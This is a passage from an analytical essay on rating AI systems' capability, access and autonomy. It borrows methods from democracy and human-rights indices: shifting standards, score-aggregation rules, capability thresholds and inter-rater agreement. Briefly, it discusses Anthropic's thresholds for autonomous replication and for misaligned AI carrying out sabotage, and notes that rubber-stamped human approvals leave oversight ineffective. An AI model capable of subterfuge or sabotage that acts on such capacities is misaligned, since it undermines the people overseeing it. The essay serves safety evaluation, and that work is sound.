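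"Autonomous agent" is more demanding. Suppose it means a system that chooses its own steps and carries them out with tools, without waiting for a person's approval. A coding agent that needs approval only to delete data mostly fits this definition, and "autonomous agent with approval for deletions" is a good diminished subtype because it specifies exactly what is missing. If a person has to approve every step, the system lacks the main feature that "autonomous" describes. Bagley's objection then applies, and "supervised agent" would be a better name. A system that only suggests code for a developer to copy and run doesn't carry out its steps either, so it is an assistant.

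This affects how people count agents. If a company runs 50 agents and 40 of them need approval for every step, it has 10 autonomous agents, although it might well advertise 50. The label "needs approval" also has to be true in practice, and it isn't if people approve steps without reading them.

### When the standard changes

According to widely used scores, governments' respect for human rights barely changed between the mid-1970s and 2010, even though democracy spread and monitoring improved. Researchers produce these scores by rating each country based on annual reports from Amnesty International and the US State Department. *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* (Fariss 2014) argues that the reports had become stricter, because monitors looked harder and in more places for abuse and classified more acts as abuse.

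The State Department's section on torture in Guatemala grew from 329 words in 1981 to 3,669 in 2001. One dataset recorded "frequent" torture in both years, but it's hard to know whether the rating stayed the same because conduct was similar or just because the later report was more thorough. The European Court of Human Rights openly changed its standard in 1999, when it said it might in future classify as torture some acts it had previously classified as inhuman and degrading treatment.

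Fariss built a statistical model to separate changes in conduct from changes in the standard. It treats respect for human rights as a latent variable, a quantity that nobody can observe directly and that researchers estimate from its signs. In a simplified version with only one cut-off, the probability that a country gets the worse of two scores for torture is

P(worse score) = *F*(α − βθ)

Here θ is the government's respect for human rights, β is how strongly the score depends on it, and α is the strictness of the standard in that year. *F* is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability.

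Suppose β is 1. If θ and α are both 0, the country has a 50 per cent chance of the worse score. If the government improves and θ rises to 1, the chance falls to 27 per cent. But if α also rises to 1, the chance goes back to 50 per cent, and the improvement doesn't show up in the score.

It is impossible to tell which of these happened from torture scores alone, because the scores depend only on the difference between α and βθ. Telling them apart requires other data with a constant standard. Fariss used five datasets on extreme events such as genocide, mass killings and political executions. Their compilers revise figures for past years when new evidence appears. The model keeps α constant for these five datasets and lets it vary by year for eight scores based on monitors' reports.

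Fariss's model, which allows standards to change, shows respect for human rights getting worse from 1949 until the late 1970s and then improving until 2010. An otherwise identical model with constant standards shows little change. The changing-standards model also fits the data better, scoring 1,321 lower on a measure that penalises complexity, where lower is better and a difference of 10 is substantial. However, the standard did not rise for every abuse. Fariss found no trend for political imprisonment, which had been Amnesty's main concern from the beginning.

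The main dispute is about using mass killings as the fixed point. Cingranelli and Filippov (2018), in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, objected that the model gives a lot of weight to these rare events and discounts more common abuses such as torture. They got similar improving trends when they replaced the scores for lesser violations with random numbers (*Online Appendix for Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*). This suggests the trend mostly reflects a decline in mass killing. If a government stopped massacring people but tortured as many prisoners as before, the model's estimates could wrongly indicate that the standard for torture had become stricter.

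Fariss (2019), in *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time*, defended the original conclusion and argued that a changed standard would mask real improvements. The better fit isn't conclusive, because letting α change would also improve the fit if torture and mass killing had followed different trends. The reports probably became stricter, given how much longer and more detailed they are, but it is much less certain how far torture declined.

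Scores can also change even when definitions stay the same. V-Dem's statistical model re-estimates past scores for each annual release, so new experts' answers can alter a country's score for 2010. V-Dem therefore warns users not to compare absolute index values from different versions of its dataset. Someone who wants to know whether a country has become less democratic since 2010 should take both scores from the newest release rather than take the 2010 score from an old report.

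### What happened to Anthropic's levels

Anthropic's policy had gone through nine versions by July 2026, and the company records the changes in a public changelog. In the 2023 version, the policy's best-known term, "AI Safety Level" (ASL), referred both to models and to the safeguards they needed. Anthropic says that since October 2024 the term has referred only to safeguards, so that the company can match them to specific capabilities rather than to broad classes of models. This is sensible, but an ASL number now describes how the company protects a model, and no longer how dangerous the model is.

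A level's requirements can also change while its name stays the same. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that ASL-3 security did not have to withstand sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. Before that, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. The company argued that the main biological and chemical threats at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of getting round them) than through theft. Even if that is correct, ASL-3 security required protection against fewer attackers in June 2025 than in April.

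The original policy also had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help. Reaching it would have automatically triggered stronger safeguards. In October 2024 it became a "checkpoint", which only prompts further testing and faster preparation of safeguards. The company said it had set the threshold while still learning about the threats, and now believed these abilities did not require ASL-3 at the level it had first considered. Two equally capable models could therefore have triggered different responses a year apart. In human rights scores, a stricter standard may hide an improvement. Here the problem is reversed, because when a company raises the threshold for a dangerous capability, a model's rating can stay the same even though the model has become more dangerous.

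In March 2025 the company dropped its commitment to define the tests for the next ASL by the time it developed models at the current one. It explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". For instance, a model might be close to a threshold for weapons but far from one for AI research, so there may be no single "next level". Since its February 2026 rewrite, the policy has used ASLs only for safeguards on existing models. For future capabilities, it sets out what argument a developer should make about the risk, because the company found lists of required controls "overly rigid".

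The threshold for automated AI research has changed the most. Anthropic introduced it in October 2024 and split it in March 2025 into one for fully automating entry-level AI research and another for dramatically accelerating progress. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

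Two weeks later, the rewrite described AI compressing two years of progress into one. This could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In April the company said it meant the first. The two rates can easily differ, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power.

In July, Anthropic addressed another ambiguity. Suppose progress has been equivalent to multiplying computing power by 9 each year. Progress from other sources then slows, so the figure would fall to 3 without AI's help, but AI keeps it at 9. A ninefold gain that would have taken two years without AI now takes one, so AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been. Under the July version, this would not meet the threshold, because overall progress has not sped up. Anthropic says the threshold is meant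 to capture the onset of dramatic self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

February's threshold was the automation of entry-level research, and July's is far more demanding. If the company announced that a model had met the July threshold, someone who read that next to the February announcement might wrongly conclude that the company's models had gone from just below a single threshold to just above it.

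### Telling a correction from a moved goalpost

Several of these changes look like real corrections. It makes little sense to keep a provisional threshold after learning more about the threat, and a threshold with two possible meanings needed clarifying. But outsiders can struggle to judge how much a change matters. When Anthropic announced the April revision, it said that neither of its two updates significantly changed the policy's substance, while the changelog lists "some substantive changes" to the threshold to better reflect its intent.

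The timing of the February rewrite is only weak evidence that the company changed the definitions to get the result it wanted. The rewrite came just after the company said it was struggling to rule out that a model might have reached a threshold, but people also tend to discover what is wrong with a threshold when a model gets close to it and they have to decide a real case.

Rating the company's existing models under both the old and new wording would be more informative. If no rating changes, the revision is probably a clarification, at least for those models. If a model drops below the threshold under the new wording, readers can see what no longer counts toward it and consider whether the reasons for the change are good enough.

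Even a good correction to the rules makes older ratings harder to compare with newer ones. The easiest remedy is to include the version in every rating, such as "ASL-3 under version 2.2". Readers can then see that two ratings may rest on different rules, but not how much the difference in rules affects the ratings.

Evaluators can check whether a level has kept its meaning by re-rating old systems, which is much easier with AI models than with countries. Suppose a model solved 30 per cent of an evaluator's tasks in 2024, and a newer model solves 70 per cent in 2026 with better prompts and tools. If the old model solves 45 per cent when retested with the 2026 methods, then 15 points of the apparent 40-point gain came from the methods. This concern is realistic, since Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as letting a model reason step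 by step, although it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. Re-rating is possible only if developers keep their old models and evaluators record exactly how they tested them.

Evaluators can use fixed reference cases to check ratings that depend on human judgement. Every year, they could mix descriptions of the same ten systems in with the new ones, without telling the raters which are which. If an unchanged system goes from level 3 to level 2, the raters' standard has probably shifted. The reference cases need to resemble the systems whose ratings they are meant to check, or the check is open to the same objection as using mass killings to check scores for torture. Ratings of ten chat assistants, for example, would reveal little about whether raters had become more lenient towards teams of agents. When a new kind of system appears, evaluators should add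 a few examples of it to the set and keep the old ones.

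## How should separate scores be combined into one level?

The three invented systems have scores from 0 to 4 for capability, access and independence from approval, in that order. System A, the top model on a sealed computer, has (4, 1, 1). System B, the shop's email agent, has (2, 3, 3). System C, the top model with access to a company's servers, has (4, 4, 1). In a ranking by power, C should be at least as high as A because none of its scores is lower. That leaves three possible orders without ties, and each follows from a rule that researchers have used to rate countries.

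Sometimes the choice of rule hardly matters. International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology* (2025) distinguishes scores that are signs of something from scores that are parts of it. Infant mortality, life expectancy and years of schooling are signs of how well a country provides for its people. They tend to move together, so an index could drop one without much harm. But the right to vote and competitive elections are parts of representative government. Many countries have had one without the other, so an index that dropped either would no longer measure representative government.

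A model's scores on ten similar coding tests are signs of one ability, and averaging them mostly removes the effect of luck. But capability, access and independence are different parts of power, and a system's owner can change access or independence without changing the other parts. To decide how to combine such parts, International IDEA suggests asking whether a low score on one reduces the value of the others, and whether a high score on one can make up for a low score on another.

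### Five rules

An evaluator who takes the *average* assumes that the parts don't interact and that an extra point on one makes up for a missing point on another. A averages 2, B averages 2.67 and C averages 3.

Multiplying the scores assumes that the parts interact. Coppedge and colleagues note that Inglehart and Welzel multiplied Freedom House's ratings by measures of corruption to get an index of "effective democracy", so formal rights count for little in a very corrupt state. The *product* is 4 for A, 18 for B and 16 for C. A zero on any part makes the whole product zero, but above zero, high scores can still partly offset low ones, and C's two 4s almost make up for its 1. The cube root of the product, called the *geometric mean*, puts the results back on the original scale without changing their order, giving 1.59, 2.62 and 2.52.

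The *minimum* is the right rule if every part is necessary and no amount of one can replace another. King and Murray defined human security roughly this way. They count a person as poor if they fall below the threshold in any area of life, and someone who faces torture next year isn't secure, however high their income. They said this meant they didn't have to choose weights. Goertz (2022), in *Exercises*, a collection of problems on concepts and methods, replies that they still weight each area. This seems right, since whoever sets the threshold for an area decides how much that area matters. Under the minimum, B gets 2 while A and C get 1. A's owner could turn it into C by giving it administrator access to every server in the company, and its score wouldn't change.

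The *maximum* assumes that any one part is enough. It gives A and C a 4 and B a 3. It is often the counterpart of the minimum. If a model is safe only when every risk area is below its threshold, then one area above its threshold is enough to make the model unsafe. The maximum also assumes that nothing the evaluator left out would have scored higher. Brancati scored rebellion in each country by its most rebellious ethnic group, using a dataset that covered only groups "at risk". Goertz points out that this assumes the missing groups were less rebellious. Similarly, an evaluator who reports a model's highest score across four risk areas assumes that the model isn't more dangerous in a fifth, untested area.

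Some concepts have no single necessary feature. Goertz calls the rule for these *family resemblance*, or "m-of-n", because a case needs at least m of n features, in any combination. Many psychiatric diagnoses work this way. So does Fearon's definition of an ethnic group, which lists seven features, such as shared descent and a homeland. Chandra and Wilkinson complained that it was unclear how many of the seven a group needed, and an evaluator who uses the rule has to choose that number. If a system must reach a level on at least two of its three scores to be graded at that level, A is graded level 1, B level 3 and C level 4.

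Under a family resemblance rule, which requires any m of n features, adding a feature to the list can let more cases qualify, whereas in Sartori's account a longer list of required features means that fewer do. Suppose a company calls a product an agent when it has any three of five features. If the company adds persistent memory as a sixth feature and still requires three, existing products with persistent memory and only two of the original features will now count as agents.

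| Rule | A | B | C | Highest to lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2 | 2.67 | 3 | C, B, A |
| Product | 4 | 18 | 16 | B, C, A |
| Minimum | 1 | 2 | 1 | B, then A and C together |
| Maximum | 4 | 3 | 4 | A and C together, then B |
| Two of three | 1 | 3 | 4 | C, B, A |

Most of these rules belong to one family. Goertz puts them in order: the minimum is never above the geometric mean, which is never above the average, which is never above the maximum. For scores s₁ to sₙ, a single formula covers them all:

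M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The formula gives the average when p is 1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, the minimum as p goes to negative infinity, and the maximum as p goes to infinity. B and C swap ranks when p is about 0.2. Nobody has a theory of AI power precise enough to choose between 0.1 and 0.3, so an evaluator who uses this formula can't really tell whether B or C is more powerful.

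Averages and products also assume equal spacing between levels, which an ordinal scale doesn't provide. If the step from 3 to 4 is as large as four of the other steps, a 4 should count as 7, which raises A's average to 3, above B's. The product also assumes that zero means "none". If the evaluator numbers the same five levels from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 4, the products become 20 for A, 48 for B and 50 for C, which moves C ahead of B although only the numbering has changed.

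The minimum, the maximum and the two-of-three rule still give the same level if the evaluator renumbers all three scales in the same way and keeps the order. But these rules assume that a 3 for access is as high as a 3 for capability, and that assumption needs to be justified.

### What the democracy indices do

V-Dem's researchers think there are good reasons both to add scores and to multiply them, so they do both. Their Electoral Democracy Index has five parts, each scored from 0 to 1, and takes half its value from a weighted average of the parts and half from their product. Coppedge and colleagues defend the average by comparing Switzerland before 1971 with Italy under Mussolini. Both restricted the vote, but Swiss people who couldn't vote could still form associations, protest and read independent newspapers. Multiplication alone would give Switzerland little credit for these freedoms.

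The compromise gives odd results in extreme cases. A country that scores 0 for clean elections and 1 for the other four parts has a weighted average of 0.75 and a product of 0, so its index is the average of the two, 0.375. A country that scores 0.5 for all five parts gets only 0.27. Anyone who thinks democracy is impossible without clean elections would rank the second country higher.

A second formula combines electoral democracy, P, with one other component, H, such as deliberation or equality:

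index = 0.25P^1.585 + 0.25H + 0.5P^1.585H

The first two terms let each component count alone, and the third rewards having both. The exponent comes from a judgement about one imaginary country, which has an electoral score of 0.5, around the point where people start to call countries electoral democracies, and a perfect score on the other component. The team decided that this country should get 0.5 overall. Write x for P raised to the unknown exponent, and set H to 1:

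0.25x + 0.25 + 0.5x = 0.5

Solving 0.75x = 0.25 gives x = 1/3, and the exponent that turns 0.5 into 1/3 is log 3 / log 2, or about 1.585. This exponent lowers the score of countries with mediocre elections, however well they do otherwise. Without it, the imaginary country, which scores 0.5 on elections and 1 on the other component, would get 0.625 instead of 0.5. A country with perfect elections and 0.5 on the other component gets 0.625 even with the exponent.

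V-Dem's formula gives 0.25 to a country with no electoral democracy and perfect deliberation. V-Dem's researchers have called elections the "sine qua non" of democracy, and Goertz objects that if elections are necessary, the formula should multiply by the electoral score. The team considers both ways of thinking about the concept valid. That is a reasonable view of a disputed concept, but it doesn't fit well with calling elections a "sine qua non". When V-Dem researchers classify countries as democracies or autocracies, they add separate minimum requirements for elections, and Goertz asks whether they would need these if the basic measure worked properly.

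Polity uses only addition and subtraction. It gives each country up to ten points for democratic features and up to ten for autocratic ones, then subtracts the autocracy total from the democracy total. Limits on the chief executive's power are worth up to four of the ten democracy points, more than any other feature, and a country can earn them without competitive elections.

The Economist Intelligence Unit takes simple averages, and Møller and Skaaning show that this lets a high score in one category make up for a low score in another. In 2019 Singapore scored 6.02 out of 10, which made it a "flawed democracy", while Guinea-Bissau scored 2.63, which made it authoritarian, although Guinea-Bissau's recent elections had arguably been more contested. Singapore's effective state made up for its elections. Some countries with only one legal party or no national elections also scored above Guinea-Bissau.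 The company deducts a point from a country's election category if its national elections are not free and fair, but that category is one of five, so the deduction lowers the overall score by only 0.2 points.

The Bertelsmann Transformation Index, from a German foundation, averages its scores too, but it counts a country as a democracy only if the country passes several minimums, including more than 6 out of 10 for free and fair elections. Møller and Skaaning find this inconsistent, because averaging lets a high score on one part make up for a low score on another, which the minimums are meant to prevent. The two methods could be compatible if the minimums decided whether a country is a democracy and the average described how good a democracy it is, but the foundation doesn't make that argument or justify where it sets the minimums.

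The Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy, which Skaaning helped build, checks conditions in a fixed order instead of averaging scores. The conditions are elections of some kind, several parties, an elected executive, real competition, votes for men, votes for women, and political liberties. A country's level is the number of conditions it meets before the first one it fails, and it gets no credit for meeting later ones. A country that meets the first three conditions but lacks real competition is therefore at level 3, even if every adult can vote.

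If an evaluator did the same for AI systems, checking first whether capability is at least 3, then access, then independence, C would pass two conditions before failing one, A would pass one and B none. This gives the remaining order, C, A, B. If the evaluator checked independence first and capability last, B would pass two and the others none. An evaluator who uses this rule therefore has to justify the order of the conditions. That is easier for democracy, where most theorists agree that elections come first.

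### How much does the rule matter in practice?

V-Dem's team compared its electoral index with five alternatives, including pure addition and pure multiplication, and found correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. The main difference was that formulas with more multiplication gave lower scores on average. Coppedge and colleagues attribute the high correlations between formulas to strong correlations among most of the index's parts. Countries with clean elections usually also have a free press, so in this case it matters little whether the formula lets one make up for the other.

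Other tests found larger effects. In *Measuring democracy*, Ozdemir, Sanver and Yazgan (2025) recombined the Economist Intelligence Unit's data from 2006 to 2020 using the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points for rank. The results differed markedly from those the company gets by adding scores, particularly among less democratic countries. They also proposed two formal requirements for a good way of combining scores, and found that addition meets only the first and the Borda count only the second.

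The Borda count is appealing for AI because it needs only the order of systems on each part, but its result depends on which other systems are ranked. If a system gets one point for each rival it beats on each part and half a point for each tie, A gets 2 points, B gets 3 and C gets 4. Adding two weak chatbots that each score (1, 0, 2) would put B ahead of C, 9 points to 8, because B beats them on independence and C does not. A level that triggers safeguards shouldn't change because another company has released a chatbot.

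The choice of rule can also affect research that uses the index. In *Should we care (more) about data aggregation?*, Gründler and Krieger (2022) built democracy indices that differed in their scales and in how they combined the same kind of data. They found that different rules gave systematically different scores to the most and least democratic regimes, which significantly changed regression results. They expect similar effects with other social science indicators.

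The choice of combining rule probably matters more for AI systems than V-Dem's correlations suggest. A country's press and elections developed together over decades, but the owner of a highly capable model can choose to isolate it or connect it widely to other systems. Systems with very uneven scores, like A, are therefore easy to create and often a good idea. The choice of rule affects the level of these systems most.

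### One score for general intelligence

The best-known attempt to combine AI scores, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025), covers only capability. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities, including reasoning, knowledge, memory and speed, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading model of human intelligence. Each ability counts for 10 per cent of the total, "to prioritize breadth". GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 58 per cent.

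In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90 per cent for speed and zero for long-term memory storage gets 9 points from the two, the same as a system that scores 90 per cent for knowledge and zero for speed. Reynolds thinks these failures are very different, because general intelligence requires the ability to retain new information but doesn't require speed.

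The psychological theory behind the score doesn't settle how to weight its ten areas. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the score with fixing those areas in advance, so a developer can't quietly drop the ones its system fails. But it distinguishes the theory, which was developed independently, from the later choices about how to adapt the tests to AI and how to weight them. Decades of research on human intelligence support the list of abilities much more than they support giving each one 10 per cent of the score.

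*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) keeps the ten scores but changes the rule for combining them. Using the formula with the exponent p, GPT-5 scores 58 per cent with the ordinary average (p = 1), 16 per cent with the geometric mean (p = 0) and 0 per cent with p = −1. Fourati's own measure averages the results for every p from −1 to 1, which gives 24 per cent for GPT-5 and 7 per cent for GPT-4.

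The 16 per cent figure depends heavily on a number chosen for convenience. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so its true geometric mean is also zero. Fourati avoided this result by replacing zeros with 0.000001. Because there are ten scores, making that constant ten thousand times larger would multiply the result by 2.5, to about 40 per cent. Fourati also notes that the new measure gives results closer to those of some difficult reasoning tests, but this is weak support, because there is no reason why 24 per cent of general intelligence should match any particular percentage of puzzles solved.

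Still, the criticism of the average seems correct. If a developer raised GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 30 per cent, the model's average would rise by only 3 points, even if the change made it useful for many new jobs. But this criticism matters only for systems that fall short of AGI. A system can average 100 per cent only by scoring 100 per cent on every ability, so at the top of the scale the average and the minimum are equal. *A Definition of AGI* therefore treats every ability as necessary for AGI itself, and lets a high score on one ability offset a low score on another only when measuring how far a system is from AGI.

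### The rules inside safety thresholds

A capability threshold is also an aggregation rule, since it turns several findings into a yes or a no. The rule takes the minimum of the findings if every condition must hold, and the maximum if one is enough. Whether a safety framework joins its conditions with "and" or "or" can therefore matter as much as how it describes each ability.

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings applies only when systems meet every condition. People must rely on the systems heavily, and the systems must have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and for subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that greatly and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The required level varies by condition, since reliance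 must be high but the capacity for autonomous operation need only be moderate.

Two of these conditions, reliance and access, concern how people use a system, so a model can cross the threshold without changing if its owner starts to depend on it more. The autonomy condition concerns what the system can do. If C worked at an AI company and its servers held the training code for the next model, the engineer's approval of its changes would not keep it below this threshold. The approvals would be part of the argument that the risk is under control.

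OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity joins two conditions with "or". A model meets the first if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It meets the second if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Either ability would be dangerous without the other, so "or" makes sense. But each condition also contains an "and", so a model that finds flaws but can't exploit them does not meet the first.

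Anthropic's threshold for automated research combines "or" and "and" rules. It is met if models could replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress has doubled and this is plausibly due in large part to automation. A doubling that came only from buying more computers would therefore not count.

The choice between "and" and "or" also changes how errors in individual tests affect the final level. Suppose these errors are independent. If a dangerous system meets three conditions, and each test has a 90 per cent chance of detecting its condition, a rule that joins them with "and" will catch the system only 73 per cent of the time. Joining conditions with "or" increases false alarms. If each of two tests has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a harmless system, the rule will flag it 19 per cent of the time. A developer who joins many conditions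 with "and" should therefore accept weaker evidence for each, particularly if missing a dangerous system would be much worse than a false alarm.

### When harm needs both ability and access

An AI system can destroy a company's servers only if it has the skill and can reach them, so averaging is wrong for this kind of harm. On capability and access alone, A and B both average 2.5, even though A can reach only one folder. Taking the minimum of the two scores gives A 1, B 2 and C 4, and multiplying them gives 4, 6 and 16. Both methods rank the systems sensibly and put C far ahead.

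Multiplying scores is better when the parts multiply in the real world. If a system has a 30 per cent chance of breaking into each server it tries and can reach 100 of them, it will break into about 30. This works because probabilities and numbers of servers have a true zero and equal steps, which levels from 0 to 4 lack. For levels, it is safer to require a minimum for each part, such as at least 3 for capability and at least 3 for access, which only C meets.

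C ranked below B under the product and the minimum of all three scores because C needs the engineer's approval and so scored 1 for independence. That score is justified only if the approval is a real barrier. If the engineer approved everything without reading it, C's scores would be closer to (4, 4, 3), and C would rank first under every rule in the table, tied with A only under the maximum. Evaluators should therefore test that approval works before letting it lower the level.

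A harder problem is that access can change quickly. An administrator could turn A into C in five minutes, while the safeguards that C needs might take weeks to build, as Astra's did. A company rule based on A's current access will require those safeguards only once the system is dangerous.

One solution is to score access at the highest level the system could plausibly reach before the safeguards are ready. If widening A's access requires a two-month review that nobody can skip, and the safeguards take one month to prepare, A's current score of 1 is fine. If anyone with a password can widen it immediately, the evaluator should use 4. Theft is another reason for caution, because whoever steals a model decides what to connect it to.

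OpenAI's handling of Astra roughly follows this approach. The rating assumed suitable tools and access, and the published test results reflect a special access programme, not the default settings that most users get. OpenAI planned to start the programme with a small group of testers and widen it later. A rating based on the default settings could have been out of date as soon as the programme widened.

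The drawback is that A and C now get the same level, so A's owner gets no credit for sealing it off. If restricting access never lowers a system's level, companies have less reason to restrict it. It therefore seems better to decide separately which safeguards the company should start preparing and which the system needs today. The first decision should depend mostly on capability. The second can depend on the system's actual access, as long as the company has to reassess the safeguards before changing that access.

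### Should there be a single level at all?

An evaluator who needs different rules for different questions may question whether to publish a single level at all. Many people who build democracy indices doubt that they should. V-Dem publishes 531 separate indicators, and Coppedge and colleagues expect other researchers to recombine the parts of their scheme for their own purposes, like a "Lego set". International IDEA goes further and publishes no overall democracy score. It rates countries on representation, rights, the rule of law and participation, and argues that these separate ratings tell users more than a "mash-up" would.

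In 2012, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy because they focused designers on the computer rather than on how people and computers would work together. A single number is particularly bad at describing that collaboration, since a system may need close supervision for one part of a mission and none for another.

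One reason to combine the scores is that decisions need one answer. A company must decide whether to release a model, and a security team must decide whether to connect a system to the servers. If the evaluator provides only a profile, someone else has to combine the scores, perhaps in a meeting, under pressure to release, and without writing down how. A similar problem arises in a dataset by Boix, Miller and Rosato, which labels each country a democracy or an autocracy. The dataset treats several conditions as necessary but doesn't include separate scores for them. Møller and Skaaning complain that coders therefore combine the conditions in their heads, where nobody else can check how they did it.

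This reply shows that somebody has to choose a rule, but not that one rule has to serve every decision. Before it sees the scores, a company could publish a rule for each decision it expects to make, and it could then publish the full profile. To decide which systems need the strongest monitoring today, it might require scores of at least 3 on both capability and access, which picks out C. To find systems with more freedom than they can handle, it might check whether independence is higher than capability, which picks out B. To decide where to start preparing stronger safeguards, it might look at capability alone, which picks out A and C. Anyone who disagrees with a rule could then apply a different one to the same nine scores.

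## Who assigns the ratings, and how far do they agree?

One imaginary evaluator scored Systems A, B and C. A second evaluator might give System B, the shop's email agent, a 2 for access instead of a 3, because the agent can issue refunds but can't change prices. Under the two-of-three rule, that one point would move B from level 3 to level 2. Raters for democracy indices can disagree in the same way about any country, and the indices differ a lot in how much of that disagreement they show readers.

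### Three ways to organise raters

Raymond Gastil originally produced Freedom House's ratings by himself. *V-Dem Comparisons and Contrasts with Other Measurement Projects* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2017) describes the process that replaced this. One analyst proposes scores for each country. The analysts, outside regional experts and Freedom House staff then review the scores in regional meetings, and a final round compares scores across regions. Freedom House publishes a written report explaining each country's rating, but it doesn't publish the scores the analyst first proposed, so readers can't see how much the review changed them.

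The Bertelsmann Transformation Index uses about 280 experts to cover 137 countries, with two experts per country, usually one local and one foreign. The anti-corruption organisation Transparency International uses this index as a source and describes its method in the *Corruption Perceptions Index 2023*. The first expert writes a report and scores the country, and the second reviews this work blind and gives an independent rating. Regional coordinators then compare scores within and across regions.

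Coppedge and colleagues count both arrangements as having one rater, because other people can revise what the experts wrote. They add that projects almost never report fully how much their raters disagreed at the start. They run V-Dem, a competitor, but the complaint seems fair, since two experts who gave a 3 and a 7 may end up with the same published score as two who both gave a 5.

V-Dem tries to find at least five experts for each question about each country, and its March 2026 release averaged 5.1. According to Coppedge and colleagues, at least three of the five should be citizens or permanent residents of the country, and the project turns away people with close ties to political parties or senior officials. The experts work alone and state how confident they are in each score. V-Dem keeps their names secret, partly because some governments might punish them, but publishes every individual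 score under an anonymous code. Anyone can therefore check whether a middling result comes from five middling scores or from a mix of high and low ones.

A review meeting can reveal that an analyst has overlooked a new election law, or that one region's analysts are much more lenient than another's. But it can also give the most senior or most stubborn person too much influence over the scores. An organisation could get most of the benefits of both independent scoring and group review by recording every score before the meeting and publishing it next to the final one.

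### Measuring agreement

Raters sometimes agree by luck. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned levels at random but used each level as often as in their actual ratings.

Suppose two raters sort 100 AI agents into low and high autonomy, and each rates 50 of them high. By chance, both would say "high" for 25 per cent of the agents and "low" for another 25 per cent, so the expected agreement, pₑ, is 0.5. If they agree on 70 agents, kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.4, which means they achieved 40 per cent of the possible improvement over chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

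Raw agreement is especially misleading when one level is rare. If each rater calls only 10 of the 100 agents high, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. If the raters agree on 86 agents, kappa is just 0.22, and only three agents are rated high by both. This matters for safety levels because the rare high ratings trigger safeguards.

Plain kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad, although confusing level 1 with level 3 is worse than confusing it with level 2. *Weighted kappa* gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with the number of levels between the two ratings:

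weighted κ = 1 − (total penalty observed) / (total penalty expected by chance)

Suppose two raters sort 90 agents into three levels, use each level 30 times, and agree on 66 agents. Plain kappa is 0.6, whichever levels the other 24 disagreements are between. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements a larger penalty, commonly the square of the distance, so the penalty is 1 for ratings one level apart and 4 for ratings two levels apart. By chance, each of the nine possible pairs of ratings would have 10 agents. Four of those pairs are one level apart and two are two levels apart, so the expected penalty is 4 × 10 × 1 + 2 × 10 × 4 = 120. If all 24 disagreements are between neighbouring levels, the observed penalty is 24 and weighted kappa is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, but if they are all between levels 1 and 3, the penalty is 96 and weighted kappa is 1 − 96/120 = 0.2.

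If the penalty for being two levels apart is 2 instead of 4, the same two results become 0.7 and 0.4. The evaluator has to choose the penalties, and any choice assumes distances between levels, which an ordinal scale doesn't provide. It makes sense to choose them before seeing the ratings, and to publish the full table of which rater gave which rating.

Coders' agreement varies widely between political questions, even fairly factual ones. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024), report reliability checks from NELDA, a dataset on elections. Two coders agreed on between 58 and 98 per cent of cases, depending on the question, with an average of 83 per cent. That average needs the same correction for chance agreement. If chance agreement were 70 per cent, for example, 83 per cent would mean a kappa of only 0.43.

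V-Dem's questions require more judgement, and its experts disagree more. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng calculate that experts' scores for a given question typically have a standard deviation of 20 to 25 per cent of the scale, or almost one point on a scale from 0 to 4.

### When raters agree and are wrong

A measure can be perfectly repeatable and still badly wrong. Knutsen and colleagues illustrate this with an index that calls a country democratic if and only if its official name contains the word "democratic". Raters would agree on every country, so kappa would be 1, but the index would count North Korea, officially the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, as a democracy.

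Training can produce agreement of this kind. Polity tested its coders' reliability for a single year, 1999, and they needed a lot of hands-on training before they were accurate enough. Coppedge and colleagues infer that other people might not reach the same scores from the coding manual alone. Training helps if it teaches coders what the definition means, but it can also teach them the trainer's habits, including mistaken ones, and agreement rises in both cases.

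Raters can also share a source, and those who do will tend to miss the same abuses. In the 1970s and 1980s, Freedom House relied heavily on publications such as the *New York Times*, which didn't cover every country in equal depth.

The cost of shared errors is easy to calculate. Suppose each of n raters makes errors with variance σ², and any two raters' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

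σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

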